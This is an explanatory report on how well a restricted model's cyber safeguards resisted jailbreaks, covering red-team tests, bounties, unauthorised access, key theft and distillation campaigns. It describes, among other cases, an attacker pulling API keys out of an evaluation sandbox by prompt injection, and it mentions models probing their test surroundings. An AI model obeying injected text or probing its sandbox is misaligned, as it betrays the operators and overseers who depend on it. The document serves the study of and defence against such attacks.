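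Researchers usually express this as a 95% upper bound, the largest share still reasonably compatible with the result. The simplest calculation solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 5%, which gives p = 0.3%. The Wilson method, which Timm and colleagues use for their intervals, gives 0.38%, so the bound is near 0.4%.

Since 0.38% of 100 million combinations is 380,000, FAR.AI's result is compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks for Fable 5, though many would be close copies of one another. The result is good evidence that random search is a poor way to attack the model, but much weaker evidence that no working jailbreak exists.

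This calculation doesn't apply to the 500 expert-guided combinations, because a person chose them. They may be the more impressive result in practice, since all 500 failed on Fable 5 even though the same combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5.

People who checked 600 responses found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, or about 85% in cyber, where the graders missed fewer. Some fairly reliable jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted. But the misses probably don't explain the zeros, because the check included 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which come from the same two developers, and people found no real jailbreaks among them.

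Each attack in the test was a single chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the models had no tools, so the zeros are weak evidence about long hacking tasks. The team didn't check whether the answers were accurate, or how much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak. It tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, so the biology result may not hold for the looser version.

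### Attacks that adapt to the model

FAR.AI also left out every attack in which the attacker, often using software, repeatedly revises a prompt based on the model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test of Fable 5 therefore omitted the methods most likely to work.

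*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request's text had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

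Persistence also helped against slightly older models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, although three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better. Still, a model that blocks nearly all single-message attacks may be much easier to break over several turns.

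Adaptive attacks need many queries to the same model, and a long series of near-identical blocked requests is easier to spot than one prompt that happens to work.

### The laboratory that tried 12,000 techniques

In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a real attacker running a search very similar to FAR.AI's, on a larger scale. An unnamed AI laboratory wanted Claude's private reasoning to use in distillation. It sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get the model to reveal it. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some requests succeeded, and the laboratory then used those techniques in a larger campaign.

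The laboratory needed only one good technique, so it could succeed even if very few worked. If one technique in 1,000 had worked, it would have found about 12. At the same rate, a search the size of FAR.AI's would have had a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. A tester who stops at 1,000 techniques can easily miss what a company with a bigger budget goes on to find.

A search for hacking help probably wouldn't go as smoothly. The laboratory could probably tell from each answer whether it had got Claude's reasoning. Someone looking for a working exploit has to run each candidate or know enough to judge it, so each of 12,000 attempts would take far more work. The safeguards on Claude's reasoning also differ from the cyber classifiers, so the laboratory's success doesn't show that the classifiers would have failed.

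### Red-teaming before the launch

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic and its partners searched for serious jailbreaks, hoping to find them before anyone else did. Most of the red-teaming used realistic offensive tasks that Anthropic wrote, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if the more capable Fable 5 failed one, the likely reason was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill.

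| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
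| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting an older attack, about five more on an adaptive method | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of a set of short tasks |

None of them found a universal jailbreak as Anthropic defines the term. Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a modest target for a model that stays on sale for months, and it makes sense only if Anthropic notices a successful attack and responds quickly.

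The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced the most worrying result. Within hours, its staff built a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's other partner had tried 30 public techniques on single requests without success. The most natural explanation is that the known techniques no longer worked, but skilled people could still build a new one within hours. After about two more days of work on longer tasks, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

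The institute was still working on that attack when Fable 5 launched. It warned that these were interim results from a compressed test, and that its staff had spent much of the time adapting their methods to long tasks. The hours they needed are therefore not a fair way to compare Fable 5 with other models.

The bounty results are less reassuring than they sound. At launch, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that roughly 1,000 hours went into the public competition, where participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar safeguards. Only the 2,000 private submissions targeted Fable 5 itself. Public attempts also averaged about 36 seconds each, so many must have been quick. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, but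 a real attacker could do both.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts wouldn't be surprising even if the newer safeguards were no better than earlier ones. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest, held in 2025, in which 339 people had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a protected Claude model. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. At a rate of one per 300,000 attempts, a run of 100,000 would find none about 70% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because the two contests used different tasks and counted attempts differently.

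Anthropic's automated attacker gives a better comparison between models. It is a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and it can rewind or restart when a classifier blocks it, as a real attacker would. It completed 73% of the short tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic points out that some of these tasks were simple and dual-use, so the 5% may not matter much. However, Anthropic built this attacker while improving the classifiers, and trained the classifiers on attacks from its automated systems. That training may partly explain Fable 5's result, and an unfamiliar attacker might complete more tasks.

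### Reports from outside after the launch

Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported a total of thousands of hours of red-teaming, including work by the US government. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, and Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 there. The programme extends the search to many more people than Anthropic could hire, and they attack the public model rather than a modified Opus. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

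Outsiders may not learn much from what these researchers find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a separate scheme on the same platform, admits people by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also takes secrecy into account, so a jailbreak posted online can get a higher severity score than the same one reported privately.

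## Getting the capability without breaking the public model

Someone who wants Fable 5's hacking ability doesn't have to get past its classifiers. They can reach the less restricted version through somebody who already has access, which defeats the vetting. They can train their own model on Claude's answers, and the copy will run without Anthropic's safeguards. Or they can use another model that refuses less, which defeats no restriction but may still get them most of what they wanted.

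### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a handful of people used Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval for about two weeks, possibly longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter and documentation its reporters had seen. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) dates the first access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model.

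The group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. One person in the group had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. To find the model, the group made "an educated guess about the model's online location", according to Bloomberg, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Outsiders are already accessing Anthropic’s new AI model* (2026). They knew the format Anthropic had used for its other models from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with AI developers on training.

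Shane Fry, chief technology officer of the security company RunSafe Security, described the method as reportedly "just changing a model name". If he is right, the contractor's login presumably already worked for other Anthropic models, and nothing checked whether the contractor had approval for Mythos Preview. The group got past the restriction on who may use the model, which was the one that mattered for Mythos Preview, without having to trick the model into anything.

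The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Hawley's *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch* summarises the account of Bloomberg's source, who said the group acted out of curiosity. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access to the model. The evidence that nobody used the model for hacking is much weaker, because it comes from the same anonymous source, who had an obvious reason to play the matter down. Later articles in other outlets mostly repeat Bloomberg's, so they add little confirmation.

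Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor's environment or affected its own systems, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. When Hawley wrote, the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a conclusion since. Its September report on misuse lists no case involving Mythos Preview. That may mean it found nothing malicious in what the group did, but the company doesn't say so.

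David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He also concluded that China must have breached the model already. His only evidence was how easily a Discord group had done it, so this claim is best treated as a guess.

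His point about numbers is sound, though. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one lets an outsider in during a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. Anthropic reached roughly 200 in June, when it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). TechSpot's lower total of 150 seems to count only the new ones. Neither figure includes contractors, and the Discord group got in through a contractor.

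### GTG-50020 and the unreleased Claude model

The Russian-speaking criminal Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, with far less success. Before turning to AI companies, the actor broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, they took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale on criminal forums.

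The actor then used the same skills against a company that supplies services to the AI industry. The company ran automated evaluations of AI systems in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The actor extracted credentials from the sandbox through prompt injection, in which an AI system follows malicious instructions in text it should only process as data. The credentials included the company's API keys for several AI providers, which are strings of characters that programs send with each request to identify the customer.

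The actor used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and several unrelated targets at the vendor's expense. A second campaign from the same infrastructure then repeated the successful method against about thirty AI companies in about four days, adjusting it slightly for each. This was a fast, cheap way to collect keys, but it never yielded the unreleased model.

The likely reason is that a key carries only its owner's permissions. A key stolen from a company that pays for the public Claude models gives the thief access only to those models. To reach a restricted model, the actor needed a key or an account belonging to someone Anthropic had approved for it, or a flaw in how Anthropic checks approvals. Anthropic says that all the keys came from customers' environments and that the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems. It doesn't describe the dozen or so avenues or what stopped each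 one, so outsiders can't tell whether any came close to working.

Hobbyists succeeded where a determined criminal failed. One of the hobbyists already worked for a contractor, and the group knew where to look. The criminal had thirty companies to attack but apparently nobody on the inside. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it noticed. Still, these cases suggest that a developer should worry at least as much about its contractors' employees as about outside attacks.

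Evaluators measure what a model can do, so they often need a version with fewer safeguards, sometimes before launch. They also run it in automated systems that hold working keys. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out stricter rules for partners that run cyber evaluations. By default, these tests should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model, and the API keys should stay outside the test environment. Anthropic wrote these rules after separate incidents in which models probed their surroundings during tests, but keeping keys out of the sandbox would also have blocked the method that worked for GTG-50020, because there would have been no keys to extract.

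### The trade in stolen API keys

Most people who steal AI keys want ordinary access that somebody else pays for. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots, and thieves search for them automatically. One French-speaking operator, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys of every kind.

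Thieves use the keys themselves or sell them to brokers. The brokers supply resellers of cheap AI access, who switch to a new stolen key whenever one runs out. Some criminals supply this market by posing as discount resellers. Their software steals the customer's logins and stays on the customer's machine, so it also collects the new login after the customer resets the old one. The group that sold fake Claude access also passed its customers' stolen logins to other resellers.

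Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a related market based on its own investigations. Threat actors use automated sign-up systems to open accounts in bulk, exploit free trials and move on to new accounts, and they use intermediary software to stay anonymous. Google's findings support Anthropic's general description of a professional trade in access but don't confirm its individual cases.

A stolen key for Fable 5 does not unlock the restricted capability, because the classifiers screen the thief's requests just as they would screen the owner's. It does get the thief past account bans, regional blocks, identity checks and payment. OpenAI can make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it has flagged as high risk, so an attacker using the key of a respectable company with a clean record might avoid these extra refusals. A stolen key also hides the attacker from investigators,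 at least for a while. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key to run attacks for roughly three weeks, and a hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks worked for a month entirely on stolen keys.

The exception would be a key belonging to an organisation approved for Mythos 5. Anthropic says some groups are looking for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, but it reports no case of one succeeding.

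### Why a distilled copy has none of the safeguards

Distillation means training one model (the student) on a large number of answers from a strong model (the teacher). It doesn't require access to the less restricted version. Developers routinely distill their own models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a laboratory does it covertly, at industrial scale and without permission.

Copying laboratories especially want the reasoning that the teacher writes before its final answer, because a student that learns the reasoning can learn how to solve related problems as well. (The laboratory that tried over 12,000 techniques was after this reasoning.)

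The student learns only from the recorded text, and most of Fable 5's safeguards are not in that text. Its classifiers run on Anthropic's side, as do the tools for analysing traffic and banning accounts. The student's owner would have to build its own versions, and a customer running the student on their own machines could leave them out.

Trained refusals differ slightly, because a student model could learn to refuse if its training examples contained refusals. But a laboratory that wants a capable model has good reason to remove those examples, and a collection of programming tasks would contain few of them anyway.

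It is less obvious that the student would acquire the blocked ability. If Fable 5 never writes an exploit for the copying laboratory, the transcripts contain no exploits to learn from. Anthropic says its research found that distillation from a leading model can still help the student develop dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when the transcripts have little to do with either. This is plausible because finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general skill at programming and long chains of reasoning, which are what the laboratories copy. However, Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and its claim is much weaker than saying that the student matches its teacher. A distilled copy of Fable 5 might be somewhat better at hacking than the laboratory's previous model but still fall well short of Mythos 5.

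Almost all the distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted Opus models, which were already on general sale. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The campaigns of 2026 therefore mostly copied abilities that the public already had, without their safeguards. They didn't extract the restricted capability, though they could bring a rival closer to it.

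### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns to seven laboratories based in China and gives a count of exchanges for five of them. An exchange is a request and the model's response.

| Laboratory | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
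| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that each campaign ran for the whole period. On that assumption, DeepSeek's daily traffic was more than half of Alibaba's, although its total traffic was only about a twelfth. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It collected the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic says the results went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model.

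Not all of the traffic in these counts was new training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant for its own model development.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model received Claude's answers. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the answers for training. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so this user got around a restriction without knowing it.

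A laboratory can also obtain conversations with Claude without any contact with Anthropic. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the purpose was to harvest users' conversations. Banning an account does not recover transcripts that have already been passed on.

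Bans have limited effect even on direct campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It can also demand proof of identity from suspicious users. It has made transcripts less useful for copying the model, too. Claude summarises its internal reasoning, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation to extract that reasoning. These measures probably make distillation more expensive, but a laboratory that can run thousands of accounts at once can afford to spend quite a lot.

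Nearly everything known about these seven campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses and has not published the traffic it based its attributions on. Its account includes no reply from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime or MiniMax. OpenAI and Google have each described attempts to extract reasoning from their own models, which makes the general pattern easy to believe. Their accounts don't confirm the 151 million figure or show that Anthropic has identified the right companies in every case.

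Some of the claims are also harder for Anthropic to check than others. It can count requests on its own servers, but it normally can't see what a laboratory did with the answers unless the laboratory used Claude for that work too. Anthropic says SenseTime did, having Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor its training runs. This would give Anthropic a surprisingly good view, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of its evidence is of this kind.

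### Zhipu's attempt on Fable 5

Anthropic describes only one campaign against Fable 5's hacking ability, by Zhipu, which trades outside China as Z.ai. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted training material on cybersecurity. Its researchers turned public collections of known software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that GLM could learn from the solutions.

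Zhipu's employees tried Fable first. Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards "degraded Zhipu's attacks" until the company gave up. The employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another US laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name. According to Anthropic, they chose those models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. The other laboratory's model solved the challenges, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

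This is probably the best evidence so far that Fable 5's safeguards hindered a real attacker. Zhipu had money, skilled staff and hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and it had already collected reasoning from Opus 4.8 on a large scale. It wanted exactly the ability that Anthropic was trying to withhold. It also had a product to release, which gave it a reason to try hard that a red-teamer may lack.

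Anthropic wrote "degraded" rather than "blocked", so Zhipu may have got some useful answers before it stopped. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Zhipu sent to Fable or what share succeeded. It also doesn't date the attempt, so outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu faced the cyber classifier from the June launch or the stricter one introduced when the model returned on 1 July.

Zhipu's needs were also unusual, because training a model takes a large and steady supply of solutions. A safeguard that stops most requests makes collecting them too slow and expensive. A criminal who needs only one working exploit for one target might carry on for much longer. Zhipu's retreat is therefore better evidence of Fable's resistance to bulk extraction than of its resistance to a patient attacker with a narrow goal.

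### Whether the restriction worked or the risk moved

Anthropic can fairly claim that the restriction worked on Fable 5, but whether it made anyone safer depends on how much worse the model Zhipu used instead was. If Fable would have given Zhipu excellent solutions and the substitute gave it poor ones, the restriction kept real capability out of GLM 5.3. If the two models were about equally good at these challenges, the restriction did little more than delay Zhipu.

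Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader and got the solutions from another company's best model. Opus 4.6 would have been a poor substitute for Fable, judging by how far it fell behind Mythos Preview on the Firefox exploit test. But without knowing which model produced the solutions, or how many of the challenges it solved, nobody can quantify what Zhipu lost by not using Fable.

Capture-the-flag challenges built from public flaws may not need the best model either, because other people have usually explained the flaws already. Fable's lead over its competitors is probably smaller on these exercises than on finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected system, so Zhipu could have switched to a competitor with little loss in performance, while someone looking for unknown flaws could not.

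Two biology cases in Anthropic's report, both begun before Fable 5 launched, show how different the results of a switch to a weaker model can be. In one, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for risky work on a bird flu virus. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block that kind of request, and the researcher used only two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have provided. Pushing the researcher towards a weaker model reduced the help they got, assuming they didn't also use another company's model, which Anthropic couldn't have seen.

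In the other case, the switch was automatic. A platform for life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models passed their requests to Claude through relays. Its developer had noticed that the classifiers annoyed these customers, so the platform sent sensitive biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Before releasing a new version, the developer ran a test that failed if any of those requests still reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code, which the developer described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. The customers presumably noticed only fewer interruptions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

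A block on Claude hardly stops users of that platform, since it just changes which company's model answers. How much help they can get then depends on the strongest model that will accept the request, which the developers of the best-protected models can't control. Safeguards vary widely between models, as FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 showed. Some of the weaker ones are Anthropic's own, since it kept selling Opus 4.6 after launching Fable 5.

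When an attacker moves to another company's model, the first developer can also no longer see what they do. Anthropic presumably knew about Zhipu's switch because Zhipu brought the other model's answers back to Opus 4.6 for grading. If Zhipu had used a different grader, Anthropic would have seen only that the attack on Fable tapered off, and might have counted that as a complete success for its safeguards. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with other laboratories where appropriate, but this helps only if they can find the same attackers among their own users.

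The worst outcome would be for the hacking skill to end up in a model that anyone can download. This would matter even if GLM 5.3 falls short of Fable 5. If Zhipu's training made it clearly better at hacking and people can run it on their own machines, no classifier can block their requests and no developer can ban them. Anthropic doesn't report how much the training improved GLM 5.3. The most direct way to find out would be to test the finished model against its predecessor.

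## What counts as a bypass, and how severe it is

Anthropic uses "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, but here a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model, while a bypass is any result in which someone gains an ability that the developer meant to keep from them. The Discord group, for example, got Mythos Preview without any clever prompting. Other people used clever prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards and gained very little, at least according to Anthropic, which considered every jailbreak of the model reported by the end of June to be minor.

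For a restricted launch, a bypass has four conditions:

- The person has no approval for the ability.
- The developer restricts that ability at the time.
- The ability comes from the developer's own model, or from a copy of it.
- The person can now do something that other available models and tools would not have let them do.

Approval can come in tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, which the company introduced on 6 October. A tester approved for one tier who gained abilities reserved for a higher one would meet the first condition.

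The list of restricted abilities also changes. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets everyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks searches of compiled programs (the form in which most software ships), because Anthropic considers them more typical of attackers. A trick that got Fable 5 to search source code for obscure flaws would have counted as a jailbreak in July, but Fable 5.1 does the same search on request.

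The third condition excludes switching to a rival's model, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable. A distilled copy counts as a bypass only if it has acquired the restricted ability.

The fourth condition is the most contentious because, under it, what counts as a bypass depends on what other companies sell. It belongs on the list because a jailbreak can't give people an ability they already have. A jailbreak that fails this condition is still a failure of the safeguards, and the developer should want to hear about it.

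### Results that people mistake for a bypass

Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and doesn't try to stop the model from revealing them, though someone who extracts one may present it as a breach. Talking the model out of a refusal is more significant, but the separate classifiers keep running in both cases. For security teams, VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes both from a bypass of those classifiers.

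An answer can also look alarming but be common knowledge. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own examples, a demonstration of SQL injection that appears in ordinary tutorials. SQL injection is a decades-old way of attacking a website's database, and Anthropic gives the demonstration the lowest possible severity. Anyone can check whether an answer is common knowledge by putting the same request to a few other models and a search engine.

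Sometimes the answer in a claimed bypass didn't come from the restricted model. On most interfaces, blocked requests to Fable 5.1 go to Opus 4.8, so a screenshot that crops out the fallback notice can't show which model answered. In Anthropic's hacking evaluations, the classifiers fired so consistently that the company treats Fable 5.1's performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's published examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them.

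A request that gets only as far as the safety margin is harder to recognise, because Fable did answer and a classifier did let through something it normally blocks. Suppose the shop owner rewords her request for a security check of her own code until the classifier allows it. She has gotten past the classifier, but Anthropic was blocking her request only as a precaution. Someone has to examine what the answer would let an attacker do to distinguish this from a bypass.

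### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic calls the shop owner's success a minor jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory just past it, without reaching the behaviour the company is really trying to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches one specific part of that behaviour. If the shop owner found a wording that made Fable write working exploits for only one type of flaw, she would have a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic expects most of these to be of low to moderate severity, since the attacker can't do much else with them.

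A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. For example, an attacker could use the same wording to get exploits, ransomware and help moving through a victim's network.

Researchers agree on the general idea of a universal jailbreak but not on the threshold. In a May 2025 safeguards document, Anthropic set it at full and accurate answers to more than half of the questions in a domain. FAR.AI set it at more than 75% of requests in a domain and didn't check accuracy. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the term to added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Its example is an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. A technique that unlocked every hacking task but no biology tasks would be universal under Anthropic's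 definition, but might or might not be under CNAS's.

These definitions leave a wide gap between narrow and universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak worked for some steps of longer attacks but not for whole attacks. It was broader than one behaviour, but nobody called it universal. CNAS would rate such a case partly by "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one message, for a conversation, or for a long task in which the model acts by itself. This seems useful to add, because a model that answers questions about an attack helps an attacker much less than one that carries it out.

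### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak in the same terms, which they had failed to do in June. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

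| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and types of attack |
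| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill at prompting language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces exploits good enough to impress a professional, but only after a week of work by someone very good at prompting, would score high on gain and low on ease. Poor reliability lowers the gain. If the model reports fifty flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply to pick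 out those three.

The grader adds the four scores to get an initial level: Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

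If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the grader stops scoring and rates it CJS-0. This is the only axis where a zero ends the scoring. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but the grader still adds up its other scores.

The calculated level is a floor. A grader who thinks it understates the danger can raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic lists three possible grounds for raising it, and allows for others:

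- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones into something materially worse.

Adding the scores can rank a public, broad, easy jailbreak that helps attackers slightly above one that helps them enormously but took a specialist months to find. That may be the right order for deciding which to fix first, but it's questionable as a ranking of danger, so graders will probably need the power to raise scores fairly often.

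The draft also gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential. It has no rule for a technique that fits both descriptions. Scoring it as easy to find would be safer, since the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding it.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines two cases, at different times, in which a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw.

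Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak gives an attacker a way into a huge number of systems whose owners don't know they are vulnerable. Its capability gain is therefore high, and the grader then scores the other three axes. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and its total might be moderate despite the worldwide emergency. The grader could then raise the level, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed grounds for doing so, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

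Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. An attacker who gets Fable to find it gains no capability, so the rating is CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique is or how many people have it. The model's output is the same in both years, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

The rule against lowering a score stops a grader from going below the calculated level. A new calculation uses the new baseline, so the rule doesn't preserve the 2021 rating.

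0DIN, the bug bounty programme that ran its old jailbreaks against Fable 5, scores jailbreaks differently. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes its scale from 0 to 10, which combines measures of how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illicit drugs and chemical threats. The March version has no hacking module. If 0DIN added one on the same principle, the Log4Shell answer would presumably get the same score in any year. Such a score is stable and easy to compare, but it measures how badly the safeguard failed rather than how much danger the answer poses.

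### How a restriction can expire without being broken

If severity depends on the baseline, a restriction loses value as other models improve. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that gap applied exactly to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open-weight models would have matched its hacking ability between early October and early November. By the same calculation, they would match Mythos 5, released on 9 June, between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

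These dates are rough. A gap measured across a set of tests may not hold for the hardest tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and an approved-access model may have been further ahead than the public models of its day. The dates still give a sense of how long restricting a particular model can matter. After that, someone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers gets capabilities they could have downloaded anyway, and a jailbreak that would have been rated critical in June is rated informational.

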